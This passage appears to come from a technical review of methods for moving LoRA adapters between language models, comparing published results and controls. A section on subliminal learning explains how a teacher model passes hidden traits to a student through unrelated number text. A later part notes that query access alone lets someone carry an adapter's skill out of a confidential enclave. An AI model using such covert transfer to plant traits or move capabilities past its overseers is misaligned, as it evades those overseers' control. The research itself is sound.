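Ramp Labs tested Cross-LoRA in a setting where native adapters make a large difference. The target model was Qwen3-8B. The 14 multiple-choice tasks included the four that Xia and colleagues used and harder ones such as TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people get wrong. Each native adapter was trained on up to 2,000 examples, and the scores are averages over three runs.

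| Qwen3-8B with | Accuracy | Recovered lift | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adapter | 0.667 | 0% | 84% |
| Cross-LoRA adapter | 0.685 | 14% | 86% |
| native adapter | 0.795 | 100% | 100% |

The transferred adapters gained 1.8 points, more than three times the average gain in Xia and colleagues' table. But the native adapters gained 12.8 points, so the method recovered about a seventh of the benefit of training, although it had earlier looked nearly as good.

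Ramp Labs wrote its own implementation of Cross-LoRA as a baseline for PorTAL, the competing method it was introducing. It calls this version faithful, but it also aligned the adapter using the two models' activations, which the published method does not do. In principle this makes the baseline stronger, but it no longer uses only model weights. Some change was unavoidable, because Qwen3-8B is wider than the smaller Qwen3 models and equation 7 does not work between them. The 14% is therefore the result for one reasonable interpretation of Cross-LoRA, and another might do better or worse. No independent group has published a test with a similarly high ceiling.

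### Similar weights and different behaviour

Weight-only methods assume that an adapter will behave similarly in two models if the directions in their weights match. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DART* by moving six video adapters from Wan2.2, a model that turns a still image into a video in 40 steps, to a distilled version that needs four. After alignment, the mismatch between the two models' weight directions was between 0.264% and 0.265% for all six adapters. Yet the copied adapters' effects ranged from 34% to −127% of their effects on the source model, with the worst one pushing the videos strongly in the wrong direction.

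They also re-tested CASA, the weight-only repair that Wang, Zhong and colleagues designed for distilled video models. The effect column shows the adapter's average gain on the target as a share of its gain on the source.

| Method | Effect | Video quality |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0% | 0.924 |
| Direct copying | −46% | 0.903 |
| CASA | −61% | 0.892 |
| DART, weight alignment only | −53% | 0.895 |
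| DART, full method | +13% | 0.923 |
| Direct copying at three quarters strength | +12% | 0.901 |

Both weight-only methods did worse than copying. CASA did modestly better than copying in its developers' tests, but those tests used style adapters on text-to-video models, while this set includes adapters for camera movement.

The averages are unstable. Reducing a copied adapter's strength by a quarter changed its effect from −46% to +12%, almost as high as DART's result, so the ranking of methods with negative scores may not mean much. Results varied widely among adapters with nearly identical weight mismatch, which is stronger evidence that weights alone do not determine whether an adapter will work. The full version of DART also runs the model on four synthetic inputs, measures how each part of the adapter changes the output, and adjusts the strength of each part to bring the effect closer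 to the original.

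## Experiments that learn a mapping between the two models

Researchers who work only from weights have to guess which directions in two models play the same role. Others train a small component on the target model to find out. Their results are harder to interpret, because a skill that appears in the target model could come from the old adapter or from the new training. Repeating the training without the old adapter would separate the two effects, but few of these studies include that comparison in full.

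### LoRASuite: a mapped adapter and 100 examples

*LoRASuite*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, uses a four-step method to convert an old adapter with a formula and then train it briefly on the task.

1. Compute a transfer matrix W_h, which converts activations from the old model's coordinates to the new model's. Both models store a vector for each token in their vocabulary, so the tokens they share provide pairs of vectors to fit the matrix to.
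2. Pair the layers by centred kernel alignment, a score that is high when two layers treat the same inputs as similar to one another.
3. Pair the attention heads by the cosine similarity of their weights, after converting the old weights with W_h.
4. Fine-tune the converted adapter on about 100 task examples, without the usual warm-up period in which the learning rate rises gradually.

On mathematics tasks, the resulting adapters beat ones retrained on the full data by an average of 1.4 points on MiniCPM models and 6.6 points on Qwen models. The method also cut computing time by 78% and memory use by 5.5 gigabytes.

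In *LoRASuite*'s MiniCPM experiment, the converted adapter barely helped until it was fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning, it raised the score from 23.85 to only 23.96, while a new adapter trained on 10,000 examples reached 42.39. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the converted adapter scored 43.80. A new adapter trained on 100 examples scored 22.82, slightly worse than no adapter.

So the old adapter was useless on its own but valuable as a starting point. The conversion may have preserved the skill in a distorted form that a little training could repair. Or the converted adapter may have learned faster regardless of what it contained, since a new adapter starts with B at zero and 100 examples may be too few to move it far. The second explanation cannot easily account for the final score, because 100 examples are unlikely to teach more mathematics than 10,000, so some of the old training probably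 survived. Converting an adapter for an unrelated task and training it on the same 100 examples would show how much.

### A re-test on a different pair of models

Chen and colleagues, who study personal adapters on phones, tried the method on the upgrade from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. The published code does not support these models, so they wrote their own version from the paper's equations. The task was to predict which of 15 tags a user would give a film. Fine-tuning used up to 100 of that user's labelled examples.

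| New model with | MiniCPM, mathematics | Phi-4-mini, film tags |
|---|---|---|
| no adapter | 23.85 | 26.3 |
| converted adapter, no training | 23.96 | 8.9 |
| new adapter, about 100 examples | 22.82 | 47.6 |
| converted adapter, about 100 examples | 43.80 | 26.2 |

On Phi, the ranking reversed. The converted adapter made the model much worse, and the short training only brought it back to its score without an adapter. A new adapter trained on the same examples gained 21 points. An adapter already trained on the general task with other people's film tags reached 57.7 after the same training.

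Chen and colleagues traced the damage to the conversion formula. For an old head with weight matrix W and adapter update ΔW, matched to a new head with weights W′, the formula is

ΔW′ = W_hᵀ ΔW Wᵀ W_h W′

If the old and new models are the same, W_h is the identity matrix and W′ equals W, so the formula should return the original adapter, ΔW. It returns ΔW WᵀW instead. The two would be equal if Wᵀ were the inverse of W, but that is true only of rotations and reflections, and weight matrices are neither. Multiplying by WᵀW scales the part of the adapter that reads each channel's input direction by the square of that channel's strength, so a strength of 3 amplifies that part ninefold and a strength of 0.5 shrinks it to a quarter.

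To confirm this, they converted one user's adapter from Phi-3.5-mini to the same model. The attention updates grew by factors of 5 to 61, and accuracy fell by 25.8 points. When they replaced the transposes with pseudo-inverses, the nearest equivalent of an inverse for such matrices, and simplified the treatment of the MLP, the conversion left the adapter almost unchanged. They report this repaired version only for the self-transfer. In the real upgrade, the first layer's attention update grew by a factor of 610 on average.

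Two other steps lost information. The transfer matrix had a relative error of 49% even on the shared tokens' vectors used to fit it. Phi-3.5-mini has 32 attention heads per layer but Phi-4-mini has 24, so the matching dropped eight heads, which held about a quarter of the attention update by squared size.

The re-test depends on one group's reading of the equations, and the original software may handle scale differently. Chen and colleagues report that the converted adapters did not cause this damage in *LoRASuite*'s own Llama and Qwen experiments, but that performance before fine-tuning was within a point of the unadapted model's. Conversion alone did not transfer a measurable amount of skill on any of these model pairs.

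### The old adapter as a starting point with full task data

If the owner still has all the task data, the old adapter can at most save time or add a little accuracy. Xu and colleagues measured both with *ReLoRA*, which learns only two numbers before training begins. It starts from

α × (the base model's update, compressed to low rank) + β × (the old adapter)

A search program chooses α and β in 20 trials. After each trial, it predicts which pair is likely to give the lowest error on 512 labelled examples. Ordinary fine-tuning follows, with a penalty, strong at first and weaker later, for moving away from the starting point.

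The table gives average accuracy on six classification and question-answering tasks after they updated Llama-3.1-8B with OpenOrca.

| Updated model with | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| no adapter | 29.8 |
| new adapter trained from scratch | 88.8 |
| copied old adapter, then fine-tuned | 89.2 |
| *ReLoRA* | 89.9 |

Training on task data alone raised accuracy by 59 points, and reusing the old adapter added at most 1.1 more. The largest gain over training from scratch was 4.6 points, on MMLU after a different update. The main benefit was faster training, as the MNLI times given earlier show, though the search took about 76 minutes on MMLU.

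Chen and colleagues found no such benefit when they compared the old adapter with a better starting point. After the refresh of Qwen3-4B, they retrained personal adapters on labelled data, starting from either the copied old adapter or a general film-tagging adapter made for the new model. Starting from the old adapter scored 1.0 point lower, and 4.5 points lower on the Phi upgrade, where only some matrices could be copied. An old adapter may therefore be a better start than random matrices but a worse one than an adapter made for the new model on a similar task.

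### CAST: imitating the source model on general text

Kari's method, Cartridge Activation Space Transfer (CAST), needs no task data. It keeps the old adapter frozen and places a trainable matrix on each side of it:

correction = P_out B A P_in x

Here x is an activation in the target model. P_in converts it to the source model's coordinates, the adapter computes its usual correction, and P_out converts that correction to the target's coordinates. The theory above requires maps in these same two places. The equations contain only matrix multiplications, although Kari describes the mapping as nonlinear. After training, one can therefore multiply P_in into A and P_out into B to get an ordinary low-rank adapter for the target.

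To train the maps, CAST runs 1,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text. The adapted source model acts as a teacher, and the loss has two parts:

λ₁ × KL(teacher's next-token probabilities, target's probabilities) + λ₂ × (distance between final activations)²

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to the next token. The second part compares the models' last hidden activations, after another trainable matrix converts the target's activations to the source's width. Kari reports that the first part alone gave superficial imitation and the second alone gave incoherent text, but provides no scores for either.

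The results are retention figures, all given as approximate ranges.

| Transfer | CAST | Cross-LoRA (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B to Mistral-7B | 85–95% | 60–70% |
| GPT-2 to GPT-2-Medium | 90–98% | 75–85% |
| Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B | 80–90% | 70–80% |

Kari estimated Cross-LoRA's performance on these pairs from figures published for similar settings rather than running it, so no experiment directly supports the claim that CAST outperforms it. The paper also omits the unadapted target models' scores, so a transfer that had no effect might still score within these ranges.

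Even if the gain is real, the old adapter may not have caused it, because the trainable maps are flexible enough to ignore what the adapter contains. Suppose A′ and B′ are the matrices of any adapter for the target with the same rank. The rows of A are normally independent, so there is a matrix A⁺ for which AA⁺ is the identity. Setting P_in = A⁺A′ gives

A P_in = AA⁺A′ = A′

and a similar choice of P_out turns B into B′. The maps can therefore produce every adapter of that rank, and they could do so equally well if A and B held random numbers. The frozen adapter influences where training starts and how quickly it proceeds, but it does not limit the result. Nor are the maps small. Between two models of width 4,096, each pair has 33.6 million entries, 512 times as many as a rank-8 adapter for the same matrix.

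Since the loss rewards the target for behaving like the adapted source model, the target could learn some of the skill by imitation alone. But web text contains few school mathematics problems, Kari's example of the tests, so 1,000 steps of imitation might teach little mathematics directly. The maps might instead learn the general correspondence between the two models, which the frozen adapter could then use on mathematics. Kari has no experiment that distinguishes these possibilities. The simplest check would be to repeat the training with a randomised adapter. Another would be to use the unadapted source model as the teacher, so that only the frozen matrices could supply the skill.

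Comparing next-token probabilities requires both models to have the same tokens in the same order. This holds for the two GPT-2 models and the two Llama models, but Llama 2 and Mistral have different vocabularies of equal size, and the paper does not explain how they were matched. Kari describes training the maps as a one-time step for each pair of models, but the maps are trained around a particular adapter, and the paper includes no test of them with a second one. Ramp Labs argues that its re-test of Cross-LoRA, which aligned activations, also covers CAST. However, the re-test did not include CAST's imitation training, so it is only indirect evidence.

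### PorTAL: a shared description of the task

Ramp Labs' PorTAL does not translate an adapter at all. It trains a network that generates adapters for several base models from a shared description of each task. The system has three parts:

- a task vector of 256 numbers for each task, which is the same for every base model
- a decoder, also shared, which takes the task vector and a code for the layer and produces a pair of small matrices Â and B̂ in a standard width that belongs to no particular model
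- an alignment for each base model, which consists of a learned code for each layer and linear maps that convert the standard matrices to that model's dimensions

The final adapter is A = Â P_in and B = P_out B̂. As in CAST, the maps are applied on the outer sides of the adapter, but here all the tasks share the same maps, which limits how closely the maps can fit any one task.

Ramp Labs trained the task vectors, the decoder and the alignment on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, using labeled questions from 14 multiple-choice tasks. To move to a new model, it froze the task vectors and the decoder and trained only a new alignment, using up to 2,000 labeled questions per task.

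| Target model | No adapter | Native adapters | PorTAL | Recovered lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.667 | 0.795 | 0.792 | 98% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.595 | 0.778 | 0.767 | 94% |

The Gemma result matters because Gemma has a different developer, tokenizer and architecture from the Qwen models. Its native ceiling is 18 points above the unadapted model, a gap that few other transfers between families match.

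Both figures depend heavily on the new labelled data. For Qwen3-8B, Ramp Labs also trained the whole system from scratch, with new task vectors and a new decoder, which serves as a control. This version scored 0.785, or 92% of the lift. Reusing the parts learned on the smaller models therefore improved accuracy by at most 0.7 points, out of a total lift of 12.8 points. Comparing PorTAL's 98% with Cross-LoRA's 14% is also a poor way to judge which method preserves more of an old adapter, because PorTAL had up to 2,000 answered questions per task on the target and Cross-LoRA had none.

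Reusing parts may reduce the amount of training data needed. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-8B, PorTAL reached an accuracy of about 0.77 with roughly 500 examples per task, while native adapters needed about 1,000. With all 2,000 examples, PorTAL was slightly more accurate (0.769 against 0.762). It also had a lower log-loss at every data size, meaning it was less confident when wrong. Ramp Labs attributes this mainly to PorTAL's smaller adapters.

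Pooling the tasks might have halved PorTAL's data requirement even without anything learned on the earlier models. PorTAL trains one alignment on all 14 tasks, so with 500 examples per task it can learn from up to 7,000 questions, while each native adapter trains only on its own task. The version trained from scratch on Qwen3-8B would be the right comparison, but Ramp Labs did not include it in the data experiment.

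The average also hides weak results on some tasks. Ten of the 14 reached about 80% to 110% of the native lift, but OpenBookQA reached 42%, WinoGrande 57% and HellaSwag 61%. Ramp Labs thinks these tasks do worse because they compete with the others in training a shared decoder. Doubling the rank of the generated adapters didn't help. All the tests are multiple-choice, so the results don't cover mathematics with written solutions, code or other long answers. Ramp Labs tested the new models only on the 14 tasks used to train the decoder, not on any new task.

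Someone who has only a finished adapter file cannot use PorTAL, because the file contains no task vector. The task's owner has to train the shared parts from labelled data, then use labelled data again for each new model. As future work, Ramp Labs proposes computing the vector from a written description of the task instead of learning it.

### Generators that write adapter weights

Some researchers train a network to generate the adapter's weights directly. *ORAL* (Khan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind used in image generators, to turn random noise into adapter weights. The model is given a description of the base model and a written description of the task with a few examples.

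The experiment used successive updates of Mistral-7B. The original model and two updated versions each had adapters for six tasks, which gave the generator 18 adapters to learn from. The generator then produced adapters for two later versions that it had not seen. These beat the unadapted models by as much as 10 points on SST-2 and 30 points on GSM8K. No task training took place on the later versions, so the improvement must come from the 18 old adapters.

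However, the generator probably didn't adjust its output to the new models. Its description of the base model is a line of text listing facts such as the width, the number of layers and the special tokens. Further training changes none of these, so all five versions would have the same description unless the text contained something more. With identical descriptions, the generator could only produce adapters suited to Mistral-7B in general, which would work on the later versions for the same reason that copied adapters do. In the *PortLLM* experiments described earlier, which have the same lead author, simply copying an adapter to an updated Mistral added 13 points on SST-2 and 26 on GSM8K.

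Khan and colleagues did not include copying as a baseline. Their ablation is consistent with this explanation, since replacing the description of the base model with random numbers did much less harm than replacing the description of the task. The theory also implies that one generated adapter could not suit two separately trained models with the same shape, because they would have the same description but different coordinates.

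Xu and colleagues compared *ORAL* with retraining on updated models. On Llama-3.1-8B, *ORAL* and a new adapter trained from scratch both averaged 88.8%, slightly below the 89.2% for fine-tuning the copied old adapter. The comparison generally leaves out the generator's training, which took 100,000 steps on eight graphics cards in the original experiments.

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAGen*, also generate adapters from written task descriptions. They treat the separate matrices A and B as a poor training target because many pairs have the same product. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, their generator therefore learns to match the product BA. It came close to ordinary trained adapters on familiar tasks and beat other methods by nearly 5 points on new ones, but these results don't cover new base models. Ramp Labs describes *LoRAGen* as able to write adapters for different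 base models, using a code for each model's structure, but notes that it learns by reconstructing existing adapters. It therefore needs adapters already trained on the models it covers.

The similarly named *LoRA-Gen* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a large model on a server to generate adapters for a smaller one on a user's device, also from a task description. It avoids training for each new task, but it does not take an existing adapter as input.

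## Experiments that transfer through synthetic data

Synthetic-data transfer trains a new adapter on the target model, using text that the source model generates with its adapter. This avoids translating the original adapter, because any language model can learn from text, even if its activations are arranged differently from the source model's.

This is a form of distillation, which Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Here the teacher is the adapted source model, and the student is the target model with a new adapter. If the two models share a vocabulary, the student can learn directly from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Otherwise it trains on the text the teacher generates. The main difficulty is choosing prompts for the teacher when the original task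 data is gone.

### How Trans-LoRA works

Wang and colleagues designed *Trans-LoRA* for cloud companies that host their customers' adapters. Such a company may not be allowed to keep the customers' data, so it can't retrain the adapters on that data when it replaces the base model. The method has six steps.

1. The adapter's owner trains the source adapter on the task data.
2. While the data is still available, the owner trains a second adapter, the discriminator, to tell real task questions from imitations that the source model wrote. Given a question, it answers "yes" or "no" to whether the question comes from the dataset.
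3. The owner keeps five examples, called seeds, after removing any private information, and can delete the rest.
4. When the new base model arrives, it receives the seeds as a numbered list and continues the list with new questions.
5. The discriminator reads each new question, and the software discards those for which "no" is more probable than "yes". This continues until as many questions remain as the original training set had, which was 250 per task in the experiments.
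6. The adapted source model answers these questions, and the owner trains a new adapter on the target model from the answers.

The discriminator filters the synthetic questions because, unfiltered, they vary less than real ones. On a task about judging causes, filtering reduced the statistical distance between the synthetic and real questions from 0.77 to 0.23. Training the discriminator takes about a twentieth as much compute as training the source adapter.

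The main test was BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of 27 difficult reasoning tasks. Llama-2-7B with its adapters averaged 43.32% on BBH, and the larger Llama-2-13B averaged 37.85% without adapters. After the transfer, Llama-2-13B reached 43.41%. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training with other kinds of text.

| Text on which the target learned from the source | BBH accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
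| None (no adapter) | 37.85 | 0 |
| Random Wikipedia text | 37.32 | −0.53 |
| The five seeds only | 39.82 | +1.97 |
| Synthetic questions, unfiltered | 41.95 | +4.10 |
| Synthetic questions, filtered | 43.41 | +5.56 |

Unfiltered questions give about three quarters of the full gain, so an owner who never trained a discriminator could still use most of the method. Wikipedia text gives no gain, presumably because the adapter's skill rarely shows in the source model's response to an encyclopedia article. This also suggests that any gain from Kari's CAST comes more from the old adapter than from imitation on general web text, although CAST also matches the models' internal activations.

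The method fails on a few tasks. In one that asks what a pronoun refers to, the target model copied the form of the seeds but wrote questions with no correct option. Raising the number of seeds from 5 to 15 improved performance on this task by 13%.

### The target model's share of the score

Wang and colleagues call their transfer lossless, meaning that the result beats both the adapted source model and the unadapted target. This is a weaker standard than matching a native adapter. The NeurIPS version of the paper adds tests on T5, an older model family. Wang and colleagues did not train native adapters for any target model in either version, so recovered lift cannot be calculated for *Trans-LoRA*.

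The scores on MMLU show why this matters.

| Test | Source → target | Source with adapter | Target alone | Target after transfer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Llama-2-7B → Llama-2-13B | 43.32 | 37.85 | 43.41 | 5.56 |
| BBH | Gemma-2B → Gemma-7B | 31.84 | 37.75 | 43.61 | 5.86 |
| BBH | Llama-2-7B → Gemma-7B | 43.32 | 37.75 | 45.41 | 7.66 |
| MMLU | Llama-2-7B → Llama-2-13B | 45.89 | 53.72 | 55.09 | 1.37 |
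| MMLU | Gemma-2B → Gemma-7B | 42.34 | 60.45 | 61.23 | 0.78 |
| MMLU | Llama-2-7B → Gemma-7B | 45.89 | 60.45 | 61.12 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the target finishes 15 points above the source, but it started more than 14 points above, so the transfer added less than a point. Wang and colleagues suggest that MMLU tests knowledge, which depends more on pretraining than on fine-tuning, and they found that longer training did not help.

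The gains on BBH are much larger, but some of them may come from learning the expected form of an answer. Training on the five seed examples alone produced a third of the gain, and so few examples are unlikely to teach much reasoning. On the programming test MBPP, Gemma-7B rose from 37.9% to 48.7% after learning from Llama-2-7B, which scored only 27.2% with its adapter. An 11-point gain from a teacher that usually wrote failing programs suggests that the student mainly learned how to present its own programs, although a student can learn from a weaker teacher. Wang and colleagues used pretrained Gemma models without instruction tuning, so correctly formatted examples could have helped them a lot.

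A control would separate the two effects. The source model could answer the same questions without its adapter, and a second student could learn from those answers. Only the difference between the two students would be due to the adapter. Wang and colleagues do not report this control.

### TiTok: training on the tokens that the adapter changed

*TiTok* replaces the discriminator with a comparison between the source model with its adapter and the same model without it. The adapted source model writes both the questions and the answers, again starting from five seeds, and produces twice as many as the original training set had. Each token y of an answer then receives an excess score:

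S(y) = log P(y | source with adapter) − log P(y | source alone)

Both probabilities are conditional on the question and the earlier part of the answer. If the adapter raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. If the probability is 0.9 either way, the score is zero, and the token provides no information about the adapter.

The software averages the scores within each answer and keeps the half of the answers with the highest averages. Within those it usually keeps the 70% of tokens with the highest scores, and the new adapter on the target model trains only on these tokens.

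When the two models have different tokenizers, the software has to map the tokens it selected for the source model to the target model's tokens. It aligns the two tokenizations at each point where they have covered the same characters. Each source token has a value of 1 if the software kept it and 0 if not. A target token that corresponds to several source tokens gets the average of their values, so it gets 0.5 if the software kept one of two. A source token that corresponds to several target tokens passes its value to each of them. The software then ranks the target's tokens by these values and keeps the top 70%. Between Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, only half of the alignments on BBH were one-to-one, so dropping the others would discard much of the text.

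The researchers also ran *Trans-LoRA* and ordinary distillation, which matches the teacher's probabilities on *Trans-LoRA*'s synthetic text. Besides BBH and MMLU, they used two tasks from LaMP, a test of personalised writing, in which the model writes news headlines or titles for academic papers in an author's style. The table gives accuracy for BBH and MMLU. For the LaMP tasks it gives ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

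| Source → target | Method | BBH | MMLU | Headlines | Titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B → Mistral-7B | No adapter | 39.7 | 55.7 | 11.7 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B → Mistral-7B | Distillation | 41.7 | 56.0 | 11.7 | 38.5 |
| Mistral-7B → Mistral-7B | *Trans-LoRA* | 41.6 | 53.4 | 15.6 | 44.7 |
| Mistral-7B → Mistral-7B | *TiTok* | 42.4 | 56.1 | 16.1 | 47.3 |
| Any → Llama-3.1-8B | No adapter | 46.9 | 46.9 | 12.5 | 44.4 |
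| Mistral-7B → Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 47.5 | 48.2 | 12.7 | 45.4 |
| Mistral-7B → Llama-3.1-8B | *Trans-LoRA* | 47.3 | 47.3 | 12.6 | 46.1 |
| Mistral-7B → Llama-3.1-8B | *TiTok* | 48.4 | 48.5 | 13.9 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B → Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 47.4 | 47.7 | 12.5 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B → Llama-3.1-8B | *Trans-LoRA* | 47.1 | 46.7 | 12.2 | 45.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B → Llama-3.1-8B | *TiTok* | 49.6 | 47.8 | 12.7 | 45.6 |
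| Llama-2-7B → Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 47.3 | 47.6 | 12.5 | 44.9 |
| Llama-2-7B → Llama-3.1-8B | *Trans-LoRA* | 47.2 | 46.8 | 12.3 | 45.7 |
| Llama-2-7B → Llama-3.1-8B | *TiTok* | 48.8 | 47.7 | 13.8 | 46.1 |

*Trans-LoRA* barely helps Llama-3.1-8B. It adds 0.2 to 0.4 points on BBH, compared with the 5.6 to 7.7 that Wang and colleagues gained on their own target models, and it changes MMLU and headline scores by less than half a point in either direction. Only the title scores improve by a point or more. Llama-3.1-8B was already tuned to follow instructions, so it had less to learn about answer formats than a pretrained Gemma. The re-run may also have undertrained the adapters, because it made only two passes through the data, while Wang and colleagues made 20 for BBH.

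*TiTok* wins every comparison, but its margins are small when the source and target models differ. Its average relative improvement over the unadapted target is 9.94% across four transfers. The improvement is 23.94% for the transfer from Mistral-7B to itself and averages about 5.3% for the other three. The lower figure is the relevant one, because an adapter already works on the model it was trained on without synthetic data. The test sets are also small, with a tenth of the questions held out, or about 25 for each BBH task and 10 for each MMLU task. The sampling error on an average score is therefore about two points, so MMLU gains of around one point are weak evidence.

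A further test supports the idea behind the token score. Training Llama-3.1-8B on only the highest-scoring fifth of the tokens raised BBH accuracy from 46.9% to 48.2%, compared with 47.6% for a random fifth and 46.8% for the lowest-scoring fifth. The adapter's effect is therefore concentrated in certain tokens. Some of these tokens could set the format of an answer, since fine-tuning changes format as well as content.

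### Recovered lift on BBH

*TiTok*'s main tables lack native adapters, but an appendix on repeated transfer includes them for two cases. After the first transfer, the target model, with its new adapter, generated a second set of questions and answers. The source model scored the tokens as before, and another adapter was trained on the result. The appendix reports single runs, so its results differ slightly from the averages above.

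| Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B with | Mistral-7B → Mistral-7B | Recovered lift | Mistral-7B → Llama-3.1-8B | Recovered lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no adapter | 39.7 | 0% | 46.9 | 0% |
| *TiTok*, one round | 43.2 | 56% | 48.2 | 21% |
| *TiTok*, two rounds | 45.6 | 94% | 51.0 | 66% |
| native adapter | 46.0 | 100% | 53.1 | 100% |

One round of transfer loses nearly half of the lift even when the two models are identical and their coordinates match. This loss comes from the text, because a few hundred synthetic examples do not capture everything the adapter learned. The loss is larger when the target model is from a different family. Measured against the same native scores, the re-run of *Trans-LoRA* recovered about 30% of the lift on Mistral and 6% on Llama.

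The second round recovers much more, which the researchers attribute to cleaner synthetic data from a target model that has already learned the task. These percentages are uncertain because the total lift is only about six points, measured on fewer than 700 test questions. Still, recovering 66% between two separately trained families is a good result for a method that needs only five original examples. By comparison, the Cross-LoRA adapters that Ramp Labs tested within the Qwen3 family recovered 14%.

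### Subliminal learning

The synthetic text in these experiments is about the task, but Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a teacher can also pass on traits through unrelated text. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instruct a model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then train a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but it may now answer "cat" much more often when asked for its favourite animal.

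Cloud and colleagues did not find this transfer between independently initialised models, and they gave a theoretical reason why a shared starting point helps. A simple case shows the idea. Let the student start from weights θ, and let the teacher have weights θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that produces the trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student by

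ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The overlap of this step with the teacher's change is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. Whatever the text is about, the student moves towards the teacher or stays at right angles to its change. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait. Its step therefore has no fixed relation to Δ.

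Later experiments on whether the starting model must be the same have given conflicting results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tests transfer between an OLMo and a Qwen model in both directions, using three animals. The animal's popularity fell in four of the six cases and rose by at most 1.3 percentage points in the other two. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models need matching internal structures, which similar training data alone may not produce. It also cites evidence that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

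*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. The paper varies the initial weights, the pretraining data and its order, the model size and the architecture, and finds that the teacher and student don't need to share any of them for the effect to occur. Its experiments used pretrained models instead of chat models, which may explain part of the disagreement. The effect also didn't depend on low-rank adapters, whereas Nief and colleagues saw it disappear when they trained all the weights.

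The effect is fragile even between copies of one model. Qwen2.5-7B normally names the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training with a rank-32 adapter on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% under an empty one. Nief and colleagues found that the best rank varied by animal, and Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

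*Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) gives a causal account of how a teacher's influence survives once its data is gone. The AdamW optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, keeps a running average of past gradients called the first moment. Xu trained one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on numbers from an owl-loving teacher and another on numbers from a neutral teacher, then transplanted only the first moment from the owl copy into the neutral copy. The neutral copy's behaviour was unchanged at first, but as training continued on other data, the transplanted average gradually carried the owl teacher's influence into its weights. Transplanting the weights and the first moment together reproduced the full effect.

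The direction of the effect depended on the later training. When Xu applied three specially designed training continuations to the same stored difference, the preference for owls changed by −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658 on a log-likelihood scale. This account covers only what happens within one training run, so it does not show whether the two models must share a starting point.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the result from animal preferences to a skill stored in an adapter. The researchers trained an adapter on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B until it counted letters with 97.6% accuracy. They had this teacher answer 11,000 general instructions, then trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the answers. The copy became better at counting letters, though it remained far below the teacher. A control copy, trained on the unadapted model's answers to the same prompts, stayed at the original 26.6%. This control, which *Trans-LoRA*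 lacks, shows that the improvement came from the adapter. Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5% after training on the teacher's answers, against 9.3% for its own control.

Hidden transfer has worked for a skill between copies of one model, but in that case loading the adapter directly would be simpler and keep all of the skill. Between different model families, the evidence favours text that openly demonstrates the task.

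### Running the adapted source model

In all of these experiments, the target model receives new matrices, trained from random starting values, instead of the original adapter file. These matrices need not be a LoRA. Wang and colleagues moved skills from a LoRA on Gemma-2B to Gemma-7B using a tuned prompt, another way of adapting a frozen model. The tuned prompt scored 43.99% on BBH, about the same as a new LoRA.

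The transfer does need a running copy of the adapted source model to answer questions. *Trans-LoRA* needs only the answers from it. The target model writes the questions, and the discriminator can be built on a third model. In the transfer from Llama-2-7B to Gemma-7B, a discriminator built on Gemma-2B gave a slightly better result than one built on Llama (45.41% against 44.12%). Anyone who can send questions to the adapted source model and keep the replies could therefore carry out the transfer without seeing its weights, including a researcher who works inside an enclave and may export text. *TiTok* needs more access because it uses the probability of each token with and without the adapter.

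Both methods need more than the adapter file to start. After one successful transfer, however, the adapted target model can replace the source model as the teacher. Wang and colleagues moved adapters from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B, then used the adapted 13B model to teach Gemma-7B. Gemma reached 45.04% on BBH, compared with 44.12% when the original source model taught it with the same discriminator.

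## Adapters trained on a confidential model

If a researcher trains an adapter on a confidential model and takes home the adapter but not the model, the adapter's usefulness depends on what else they take with them. It also depends on how much the adapter adds to what they could do with an open model and the same training data.

### Rules about what may leave

Services that host open models let users download the adapters they train. Tinker, for example, is a training service run by the company Thinking Machines, which does the computation on its own machines. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 502* exports a rank-16 adapter for the open model Qwen3.5-4B as a short settings file and 146 megabytes of matrices, which the user loads onto a separately downloaded copy of the model. Since anyone can download Qwen3.5-4B, the adapter contains no information about it that isn't already public.

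Companies that offer fine-tuning of closed models usually keep both the base weights and the fine-tuned weights private. The customer uploads examples, then sends requests to the adapted model through the company's interface.

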